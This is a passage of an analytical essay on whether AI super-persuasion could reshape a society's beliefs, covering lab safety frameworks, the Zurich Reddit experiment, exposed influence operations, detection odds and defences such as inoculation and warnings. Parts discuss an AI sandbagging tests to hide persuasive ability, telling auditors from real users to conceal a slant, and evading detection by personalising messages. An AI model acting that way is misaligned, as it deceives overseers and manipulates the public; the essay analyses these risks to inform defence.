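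Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion before release and rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring users afterwards. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offers tools against AI-manipulated content, told them this was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

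He is only partly right. Testing single conversations with a thousand people, for a quarter of an hour each at £12 an hour, costs £3,000. But testing how a model can affect someone over several months takes that long, and a leading model is typically overtaken after about seven weeks, before such a test could finish.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Flynn, King and Dragan announced a Google DeepMind threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) records people's attitudes and then randomly assigns them to an AI explicitly told to steer them, an AI not explicitly told to, or a comparison group without AI. Researchers then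 measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. The second group could show whether a model manipulates people without being told to.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still classes the threshold as exploratory. Google recommends less security against theft for a manipulative model than for one that could automate AI research, reasoning that the harm would come more slowly and that society could defend itself. Both assumptions contradict the fourth premise. If they are wrong, the weights of a super-persuasive model would have too little protection.

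Google's testing schedule also leaves a gap. Google promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release, but for later versions it first checks whether the model has changed enough to need another. That check uses measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, which are poor signs of persuasiveness. A gain like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o could therefore go undetected unless Google also ran some of its specific tests, which it says it may do.

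The final version of the European Union's Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models includes harmful manipulation among four risks that companies that follow it must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An earlier draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional, which worried some members of the European Parliament, Goldman and Kahn report.

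Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they show that the model is about as safe as one that already complies or they cannot find qualified evaluators (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Kris Yotam's wiki). The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) complained that the wording on democratic processes was too abstract to act on, and wanted the Code to name specific threats such as vote suppression.

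OpenAI has since brought manipulation back as one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy the Code and a Californian law. OpenAI describes rising tiers of danger for hacking, weapons and loss of control. It gives none for manipulation, and has not committed to any particular action at any level of that risk. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

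A model used only inside the company that built it gets the least scrutiny. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they get around human oversight. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research institute GovAI, welcomes the latest changes but finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Colleagues would be the main obstacle to a chief executive who wanted a persuasive model for private use, without the restrictions placed on the version sold to customers.

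If the first mover is an AI, it might also hide the ability from its developers by deliberately doing badly in tests, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities that need more research before the company can measure them rigorously.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Even when everyone knows that AI can persuade, people may not notice when it does. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" for any reply that changes their mind.

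The researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some comments were generic. Others used the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second AI had guessed from their posting history. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

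No member of the forum exposed the experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it in March 2025, after collecting their data, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Members were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

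This is weak evidence about persuasion. The work never went through peer review, and nobody randomly assigned posters to a human or an AI, because the human comments were simply those people had written on the forum. A delta is awarded publicly by someone who asked for counter-arguments, and it doesn't record how much their view changed or whether the change lasted. We also can't tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the invented rape victim.

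The Reddit study is somewhat better evidence about secrecy. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But the forum forbids members to accuse one another of bad faith, so anyone with suspicions was supposed to take them privately to the moderators. Reddit's automatic filters also reportedly blocked many of the accounts early on, but for spam-like behaviour, without identifying what the accounts were for.

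### Influence operations that came to light

Researchers and companies have also exposed real campaigns. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to run over 100 fake political accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should comment on, like or share someone else's. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real people, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic found the operation by examining how customers used its service. It thought the work resembled that of state-backed campaigns, but could not confirm who the clients were.

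Two months later, OpenAI described several operations it had found on its service. In one, apparently from China, the operators used ChatGPT to write posts and then replies to them, to make it look like people were having a discussion. They also used it to draft performance reviews of their own work, which probably helped the investigators. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, said that using AI generally didn't get these operations more engagement.

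In October 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts had shared an AI-generated video of an Israeli strike on Evin prison in Tehran while the real bombing was still going on. The researchers concluded from this timing and other clues that an Israeli government agency or a contractor was the most likely sponsor, though they couldn't prove it. Few real users seem to have engaged with most of the posts.

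In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had inadvertently revealed a much larger operation by asking ChatGPT to polish reports on it. The operation was a campaign to intimidate and discredit critics of the Chinese government abroad. It produced most of its content with other tools, so OpenAI might never have learned of it if he had written the reports without ChatGPT.

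Political campaigns and covert operations have since moved closer to the technique that worked in the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that both now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public, and cite a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

These cases include only the campaigns that investigators found, and more careful ones would be missing, so they don't show that covert AI campaigns generally get caught and achieve little. AI companies can examine only what happens on their own services, so they can't see what an operator does with an open-weight model on private computers. Still, a campaign big enough to change a society's beliefs would need far more conversations than any of these operations held, and each one could expose it.

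### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose that each conversation has a probability *p* of being recognised as manipulation and reported, and that the reports are independent. The probability that *n* conversations produce no report at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If *p* is one in a million, the chance that every conversation goes unnoticed is 1/e, or about 37%, for a million conversations and about 0.7% for five million. One report may not be enough to start an investigation, so the table also gives the chance of fewer than ten reports.

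| Conversations | Expected reports | Chance of no report | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | almost 100% |
| 5 million | 5 | 0.7% | 97% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 46% |
| 20 million | 20 | practically zero | 0.5% |

If it takes ten reports rather than one to expose the first mover, it can hold several times as many conversations, but still too few to reach each of 50 million adults once. To have an even chance of talking to all of them once without any report, *p*, the chance that a conversation leads to a report, would have to be about one in 72 million. For weekly conversations over a year, it would have to be about one in 3.75 billion.

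Nobody knows the real value of *p*, the chance that a conversation leads to a report. The Zurich experiment produced no reports in 1,700 attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 600. At that rate, a campaign would produce its first report after about 600 conversations, on average.

A careful persuader could lower the odds of detection by avoiding journalists, psychologists and anyone else likely to notice. But *p* would rise after one credible press report, because millions of people would reread their old conversations.

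### Reports that may not add up

In the calculation, every report is a step towards discovery. A defender of the argument can reply that private, personalised conversations leave no common message to compare. Investigators usually connect fake accounts through repeated phrases, shared images or suspicious timing. A persuader that wrote something new for each person would leave none of these. One user might complain that the chatbot had been oddly cold about her trade union, and another that it kept recommending solitude. Neither would have much reason to think the two complaints were connected.

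Genuine reports would also be far outnumbered by mistaken ones. If a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and one in 100,000 complains of bias each week, the company receives 8,000 complaints a week. Fifty accurate complaints spread over a year would be very hard to pick out.

This reply makes the table a much weaker guide to when a campaign would be discovered. But the campaign could still be detected, because a first mover that wants to install one belief system has to push everyone in roughly the same direction, even if the wording differs from person to person. Investigators could look for that direction by asking the chatbot the same questions from thousands of test accounts with different histories, or by comparing the opinions of people who use it with those of similar people who don't. With 10,000 people in each group, a survey would usually detect a difference of two percentage points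 in support for a position, although the researchers would then have to show that the chatbot had caused it.

Test accounts only work if the system can't recognise them. From about 2009, Volkswagen's diesel cars used software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Drivers had no way to notice. The deception began to come to light in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI that could tell real users from auditors might also hide its behaviour during tests, and for just as long, unless people handed over records of their real conversations.

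The easiest campaign to hide is therefore probably a slight slant in a popular chatbot. Users know which company owns it and that it can be persuasive, and they start the conversations themselves, so there are no strange accounts to investigate. Users quickly notice a crude slant. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users spotted it within hours. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. If the change had been mild and had affected only answers about South Africa, it might have gone unnoticed for months.

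Insiders could also expose the first mover, and personalisation would not prevent that. If 50 people know about a campaign and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for two years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A company could improve its odds by telling fewer people, but it would still need people to train the system, run it and check whether it works. An AI acting on its own would need no human accomplices, which is one reason the secret version of the argument fits a rogue AI better than a company.

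### Could it already be happening?

Some people suspect that governments or technology companies already steer our thoughts in secret. They point out that social media companies can test combinations of posts on millions of users and keep whatever works, so these companies may have found techniques that no psychologist knows about. A feed could show accurately what is popular 98% of the time and use the trust this earns to decide what becomes popular the other 2%. It could also make an idea embarrassing by ensuring that people mostly hear it from fools. Nobody could tell whether this was deliberate, because there are always plenty of foolish people around.

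Facebook has shown that a platform can experiment on a great many people without their noticing. For a week in January 2012, it changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts 689,003 users saw in their feeds, and the public found out only when the researchers published their results in 2014. But the effect was tiny. Users who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

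Around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. After three months, the change had hardly affected their political attitudes. This makes it less likely that ordinary feeds were already steering people's politics strongly. It does not rule out that a feed designed to persuade could have a larger effect, because Meta had designed its algorithm to hold people's attention, not to change their views.

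Leaks also count against the idea. Edward Snowden revealed extensive secret surveillance in 2013, and the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021. Neither leak exposed a system that could reliably change what people believe. Supporters can answer that the best-kept secret programmes don't leak, and they argue that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who says our minds are safe. But if both leaks and the absence of leaks fit the theory, neither is evidence for or against it.

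It is quite plausible that a platform could slightly bias what people read without their noticing, and some platform may well be doing so now. A system strong enough to replace a belief system is much harder to reconcile with what we see. Its owner would be strongly tempted to profit from it, and political advertisers would pay a lot for it, but they still buy advertisements that persuade hardly anyone.

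## How resistance forms, and how fast

A first mover whose campaign becomes public can still succeed if it changes most minds before people learn to resist. How long it has depends on the kind of resistance. People can grow suspicious through experience, learn from a teacher before they meet the persuader, or find out from a label or warning what they are dealing with. Other people or software can also check messages for them.

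### Learning from experience

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argue that people become wary as they gradually learn who tries to persuade them, what those persuaders want and which tactics they use. Once people recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently. A shopper may hurry to buy the first time she hears that there are only two left, but by the tenth time she concludes that the shop is trying to rush her.

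Individuals take years to learn to resist persuasion. Children generally don't understand that advertisers are trying to persuade them until they are about seven or eight. But people also pass on what they have learned, so someone can know to ignore "Nigerian prince" emails without ever having lost money to the scam.

Online advertising gives a rough idea of how fast a society learns to resist persuasion. In 1994, about 44% of the people who saw one of the first banner advertisements reportedly clicked on it. By about 2001, the typical rate was below 1%. Growing suspicion explains only part of the fall, because banners had also lost their novelty and appeared on far more pages, and clicking on an advertisement doesn't mean being persuaded by it. Still, the fall took years, and people learned to ignore banners without being taught.

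People can learn to discount an AI much faster when they can tell that it is wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 708 people a ten-question quiz with rewards for correct answers. Half chatted with a human who earned money by persuading them, and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chance determined whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer on each question. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful. They chose the answer Claude argued for 68% of the time, and the answer a human argued for 60% of the time.

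Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the same humans and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead had practically disappeared by the end, while the humans did not become less persuasive.

The decline was statistically clear only when the AI argued for wrong answers, and it seems to have come from people noticing that the AI was wrong. After Claude argued for a wrong answer while the quiz taker remained at least 80% sure of the right one, people followed Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. The AI's style may also have contributed, since both models repeated the same rhetorical patterns more often than the humans did.

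Liu and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance, and newer models may be less repetitive. There also seems to be no comparable test of political persuasion over weeks or months. The biggest limitation is that the quiz takers sometimes knew the answer. The assistant that Barnes imagined in *Risks from AI persuasion* would be right about everything its user could check, so the user would never catch it being wrong. Moral and political questions also have no agreed answers to check against.

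Experience also helps less when the persuader mostly presents evidence, because an honest expert would do the same and there is no obvious trick to recognise. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections.

Kokotajlo accepted that people had learned to resist older kinds of persuasion, but he expected automated persuaders to learn faster because they get feedback from the whole population. Suppose a system holds a million conversations a day and can measure how far each one moves the listener. It could try a hundred versions of an argument on 10,000 people each and, by evening, estimate how well each version worked to within about a point. A listener who sees through one version has learned about only that one, and the system could drop it before most people had heard about it.

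### Preparing people in advance

People can also learn to resist before they meet the persuader. In 1961, the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested whether something like vaccination could protect beliefs. They chose beliefs that Americans almost never heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students who read an attack on such a belief rated it about 6.6 on a 15-point scale, compared with 12.6 among students who read no attack. Reading arguments for the belief beforehand hardly helped, but students who had first read some objections and replies to them rated it about 10.3 after the attack. In another experiment that year, this method also protected students against objections they had not seen before.

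The beliefs that everyone in a society shares may be the easiest for a super-persuader to attack, because people have had little practice defending them. Most people have argued about taxes, but few have had to explain why their country should hold elections.

McGuire's approach became known as inoculation theory. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of later research, describes two ways inoculation works. It makes people want to defend themselves, and it shows them a weakened example of the attack. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found an average benefit of 0.43 standard deviations, which would be about 11 points if people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points.

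Psychologists have since brought the method online, where they call it "prebunking". Most of them now teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, because nobody can refute every false claim in advance. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden made a game called *Bad News*, in which players learn six common techniques by producing misinformation. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), they and their colleagues then tested five short videos on techniques such as scapegoating, false dichotomies and emotionally manipulative language.

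In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content. In a trial on YouTube with 22,632 people, they improved recognition by about 5%. That is a small gain, but each view cost as little as five cents. At that price, showing a video to 50 million adults would cost about $2.5 million, roughly twice the basic computing cost of having an AI talk to each of them once.

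It is less clear that people use these skills when nobody is testing them. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in the UK real misinformation in a simulated social media feed. Inoculation reduced engagement with it more than tags marking posts as false did. But Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, found that inoculation had only a limited effect. They point out that someone can identify emotional manipulation when a researcher asks about it and still not notice it while scrolling.

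Protection from inoculation also fades. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research in which people still had full protection against climate misinformation after a week. But inoculation typically weakens over several weeks, according to *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*. The benefit of playing one misinformation game for 15 minutes had worn off after two months, but it lasted three months in people the researchers tested repeatedly. Based on five studies, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* links this fading to forgetting and recommends occasional reminders. A society that relied on inoculation would therefore have to keep repeating it, much as a persuader has to keep repeating its message.

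Some critics think that inoculation makes people distrust everything instead of improving their judgement. Someone who learns to rate every headline as less reliable will reject more false headlines, but also more true ones. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on *Bad News* and similar games, and concluded that the games had mostly made players readier to call any news false, without making them better at telling which news was false.

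A later analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues, covering 33 experiments and about 37,000 people, found instead that inoculation improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news and did not make them more distrustful overall. Two of its authors had also worked on the YouTube trial, so they weren't neutral, but the analysis included far more data than the 2023 reanalysis.

A bigger problem is that the videos prepare people for a different kind of persuader. Viewers learn to notice scapegoating and emotional language, while the most persuasive AI systems relied on facts and evidence. A video could warn about one-sided evidence, but this would be much harder to spot because viewers would have to notice what was missing. And if the first mover has discovered a new technique, outsiders can't make a video about it until they work out what it is.

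### Labels and warnings

Lawmakers have mostly wanted AI to identify itself. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. But knowing this doesn't seem to make the chatbot less persuasive.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI wrote it, others that a human expert did, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by almost 10 points on average. The labels made no detectable difference to this increase, although about 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

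Some other experiments seem to contradict this, but they measured people's opinions of the messages. The 2024 review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes research in which people judged arguments less persuasive, and liked vaccine messages less, when a label attributed them to AI. People may think less of an argument because a machine wrote it and still change their minds just as much.

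*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In the week before the EU rule took effect, 1,500 people in the UK talked with a chatbot campaigning for one of 60 policies. The chatbot's instructions were the same for everyone.

| What people saw | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
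| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

(These are changes from before to after the conversation, without a control group that nobody tried to persuade.)

The label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Prior knowledge can't fully explain the result from Gallegos and colleagues, since 39% of the people in their study who saw no label thought a human had written the message. People may care more about whether a message seems well supported than about who wrote it.

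The fuller disclosure revealed which side the chatbot would argue for and that it had instructions to hide its goal. People who saw this disclosure argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they weren't detectably angrier. The disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive, but the chatbot still moved opinions by 6.3 points.

People running a secret AI persuader won't publish its instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that doesn't require anyone to know what the AI is trying to do. The warning told people that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing with GPT-4.1 or one of fifteen other political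 questions with Grok 4.5.

Such warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, though this was only about two points in absolute terms. Telling people which side the AI would take as well made no detectable difference. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, but it suggests that a general warning might work about as well as a specific one, and that a society could therefore prepare for a hidden campaign before discovering it.

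Warnings don't always work, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, after randomly making a fifth of the books "sponsored". Of those who used a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those who used an AI assistant instructed to promote those books. Warning people in advance and marking the books as sponsored reduced the 61% only to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

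The results may differ from those of the political experiments because people had no opinion to defend. They wanted a book, and a sponsored one may be perfectly good. If so, warnings protect people less from a slanted chatbot they have asked for help than from one that argues with them.

People's alertness can still reduce a persuader's influence if it forces the persuader to hide its intentions. When Salvi and colleagues told the AI to conceal its intentions, the share of people who noticed any bias fell from 22% to 15%, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61% to 41%. Choosing at random would have given 20%, so hiding removed about half of the AI's influence.

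Nobody knows how long a warning keeps working. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people may get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly. This is plausible, given how habitually people dismiss cookie notices.

### Friends, institutions and proof of identity

People rarely decide what to believe entirely alone. Someone with a startling new conviction will usually mention it to another person, who can object. This takes hours or days and needs no special technology. It also works against unfamiliar methods of persuasion, since a husband can notice that his wife has started talking strangely even if he doesn't know how a chatbot persuaded her.

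But the defence weakens as the campaign succeeds. Suppose a person has five close friends, and the persuader reaches people at random. When it has converted 10% of the population, there is a 99% chance that most of those friends are still unconverted. The chance falls to 84% once 30% of the population is converted, and to 50% once half is. In practice, friends tend to read and believe similar things, so some circles would lose their protection much earlier than others. The persuader could also advise people not to discuss the subject with anyone who wouldn't understand, as cults often do.

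Newspapers, universities and professional fact-checkers can investigate claims that friends can't, but *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* points out that fact-checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation. False claims can also keep influencing people after a correction. AI may help, since chatbots can debunk even conspiracy theories that are only days old.

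Another defence is to check who is speaking. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests giving people ways to verify that they are talking to a human. A platform could require each account to belong to a real person, which would make it much harder to create a crowd of fake supporters. This wouldn't prevent persuasion by a chatbot that people knowingly use, or by a human who repeats what an AI "coach" tells him to say. Like labels, verification shows people who is speaking but not what the speaker wants.

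### Assistants that screen messages

The most ambitious proposed defence is to give everyone their own AI assistant. In a popular podcast's discussion of AI risk, analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that a persuasive AI would end up talking to its target's assistant, which would be at least as smart and would block the attack like a spam filter. He expected attackers and defenders to keep countering each other indefinitely, as with earlier technologies.

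Such an assistant would read each message before its user did. It would work out what the sender wanted the user to believe or do, check the factual claims, and look for important evidence the sender had left out. It could then block the message, replace it with a short summary, or add a warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, which is a step in this direction.

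Even simple screening might help a good deal. The assistant could show the kind of warning that halved political persuasion, but only when it was relevant, so that people would tire of it more slowly. It could also summarize messages. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write short messages slowly, so cutting every 294-word reply to 50 words might have a similar effect.

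Unlike people, spam filters also learn from the whole population. When enough users report a message, the filter can block similar ones for everyone. So Kokotajlo's point about speed applies much less to people with good software than to people on their own.

False alarms would be a problem, however. Suppose one message in a hundred is manipulative, and the assistant catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of honest messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 198. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false, so users would probably start to ignore them. The assistant would also have to decide what counts as manipulation when every statement in a message is true, a question philosophers haven't settled.

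The assistant fails completely as a defense if its owner is the persuader. It could let the owner's messages through, block those of competitors, and flag a whistleblower's warning as manipulation. It might also change what users believe without arguing for anything, by leaving things out of their summaries. In the bookshop experiment, where the assistant served someone other than the user, over three-quarters of the people it steered noticed no bias.

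People might also become locked in to one assistant, as Barnes imagined, after letting it filter most of their information, including the news. Checking such an assistant would require a second one from a different company, or an open-weight model running on the person's own computer. Many people don't even get a second medical opinion, so most would probably rely on one assistant.

### The cost of resisting

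Resistance can also do harm if it makes people stubborn towards good arguments, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. Stubbornness could be sensible for someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones, but it would be bad for a society that still has things to learn.

Suppose someone hears ten arguments in a year, seven for true conclusions and three for false ones, and each moves their beliefs two points toward its conclusion. They end the year 7 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 8 points closer to the truth. If they halve the weight they give to every argument, they end only 4 points closer. If they could halve the weight of just the three arguments for false conclusions, they would end 11 points closer. Blanket distrust helps only when most arguments are for false conclusions. That could happen in a society under attack by a super-persuader, but blanket distrust would be a poor habit to adopt years in advance.

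The evidence on whether people become stubborn in this way is mixed. In the quiz, people became significantly less willing to follow the AI only when it argued for wrong answers, so they seem to have distinguished good advice from bad. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but they didn't test whether the warning also made people resist true and useful arguments, such as those of a chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories.

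Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who learned about the chatbot's aim thought worse of the campaign's methods and wanted stronger penalties for it. A health agency that disclosed its aims might therefore lose half of its persuasive effect and some of its reputation, while a campaign that hid its aims would avoid both losses.

People with the strongest views may also be the most stubborn. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk with chatbots that argued from political values. Moderates who were open to other views seemed the easiest to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. This finding is exploratory, but if it holds more widely, AI persuasion could leave a society with fewer moderates and with extremists as determined as before, without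 anyone planning it.

Parents in the filtered communities that Barnes feared would also control what their children saw. The filters would protect members well from a hostile super-persuader, but would block anyone who could show them that they were wrong.

### How fast each defence works

The experiments measured how quickly a defence works on one person after someone has provided it. Most of the other speeds are guesses.

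| Defence | How quickly it works | How long it lasts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying that a message comes from AI | No detectable effect | Not applicable | Measured |
| Warning that the AI may want to persuade | Within one conversation | Unknown | Speed measured, duration not |
| Discounting an AI after catching it out | Within ten quiz questions | Unknown | Measured, but only in quizzes |
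| Inoculation by video or game | Within minutes | Weeks, or about three months with repeated tests | Measured for ordinary misinformation |
| Growing familiarity with a new kind of persuasion | Several years | Perhaps permanently | Guess based on banner advertising |
| Objections from friends and family | Hours or days | Until the persuader converts them too | Guess |
| Corrections by institutions | Days or weeks | Unknown | Guess |
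| Screening assistants | Seconds once installed, but perhaps years until most people have one | While the owner is honest and keeps them up to date | Guess |

A society also needs time to notice the danger, agree on a response and deliver it. A company could add a warning to its chatbot for hundreds of millions of users within a day, unless the company itself was the persuader. Governments are much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot took effect more than five years later.

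A general warning could avoid most of this delay, because schools, newspapers and chatbot companies could start giving it now. The experiments tested people right after they had read the warning once. Nobody has measured how well it works on people who have seen it every day for a year.

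## Gradual spread against a sudden head start

Most of these defences would take months or years to reach a whole society. The main objection to the argument is that people would have that long, because persuasive AI would come by gradual spread. People who raise this objection usually have one or more of three claims in mind:

- Weaker persuaders will arrive first, and people will learn from them.
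- Rivals will soon get the same tools and argue back.
- Defences will improve as fast as persuasion, because both use the same technology.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, every company might have an equally persuasive chatbot while hardly anyone installs a defence.

### LeCun's case for gradual spread

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made versions of all three claims in a 2024 interview. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he denied that superintelligence would be "an event" in which somebody discovers the secret and switches on a machine that takes over. He expected AI about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot to come first, and many groups to then improve it, learning to control their systems as they went. He compared this to jet engines, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of adjustments without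 finding a general principle of safety.

The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked LeCun about an AI that could convince anyone of anything. LeCun replied that every advance in history had met a countermeasure. He also said breakthroughs would spread very quickly, because engineers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, and just knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. His example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which he said others had reproduced within three months.

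That seems generous. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and rival programs took roughly another year to start beating top professionals regularly. Fridman brought up a harder case, nuclear weapons. Everyone knew from August 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible, but the Soviet Union took four years to test one, even with help from spies, and there is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. LeCun answered that AI would improve continuously, so there would be no equivalent of the bomb. He may be right, but this is a forecast that the history of countermeasures doesn't establish.

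Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both men agreed about the current state of the technology and regarded human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could settle both questions, although the evidence about recovery might come too late to be useful.

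LeCun's optimism also depends on people having a choice of AI assistants. He called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else, because a few companies could then control what everyone reads. He wanted open-source models so that people could build assistants for many different cultures and opinions. His argument therefore gives little reason for optimism if whoever first gains the advantage in persuasion already owns most people's assistants.

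Another version of the objection concerns how societies react. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* tries to refute a friend who thought that people push back against strange events even before they can explain them. If the friend is right, people could start resisting before anyone had worked out what the persuader was doing.

The dictators cited in the post's reply show that a society can react too weakly or too late. But Hitler became chancellor more than thirteen years after joining his party, and he campaigned in public for most of that time. His career is poor evidence that anyone could do the same suddenly or secretly.

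### Practice against weaker persuaders

Some evidence suggests that people can prepare for persuasion they haven't met yet. McGuire's students gained protection against objections they had not seen, and a general warning about AI roughly halved political persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a game in which people played a language model in training. Afterwards, AI persuaders had less success with the players, whether or not they used manipulation. The players hadn't rehearsed answers to particular arguments, so they may have learned something more general, but nobody has tested how long the effect lasts.

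Preparation helps against today's AI systems, but it may not help against a much stronger one, and it may make people overconfident. If people learn to recognise AI manipulation by its flattery and repetitive phrasing, they may be less careful with a system that doesn't show these signs.

Years of ordinary use may also teach people to trust AI when they shouldn't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that participants in persuasion experiments have often never used the system before, while in real life people use the same assistant for months or years. With experience, they might learn to trust only accurate systems. But their trust could instead depend on how agreeable and confident a system sounds, which has little to do with its accuracy. In that case, gradual progress would mostly get people used to trusting AI.

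Gradual change is also harder to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a days-old update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users had complained because the change was abrupt. If the company had made the model slightly more flattering every month for two years, users might never have thought to complain.

### Rivals with the same tools

If one AI moves people 13 points towards a policy and an equally persuasive one moves them 13 points back, opinion should change little, provided people listen to both. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes expected assistants trained on their users' ratings to give compelling arguments for what the user already believed and weak versions of the arguments against it, because users would like this best. Both sides could then have equally good assistants and each become surer of what it already believed.

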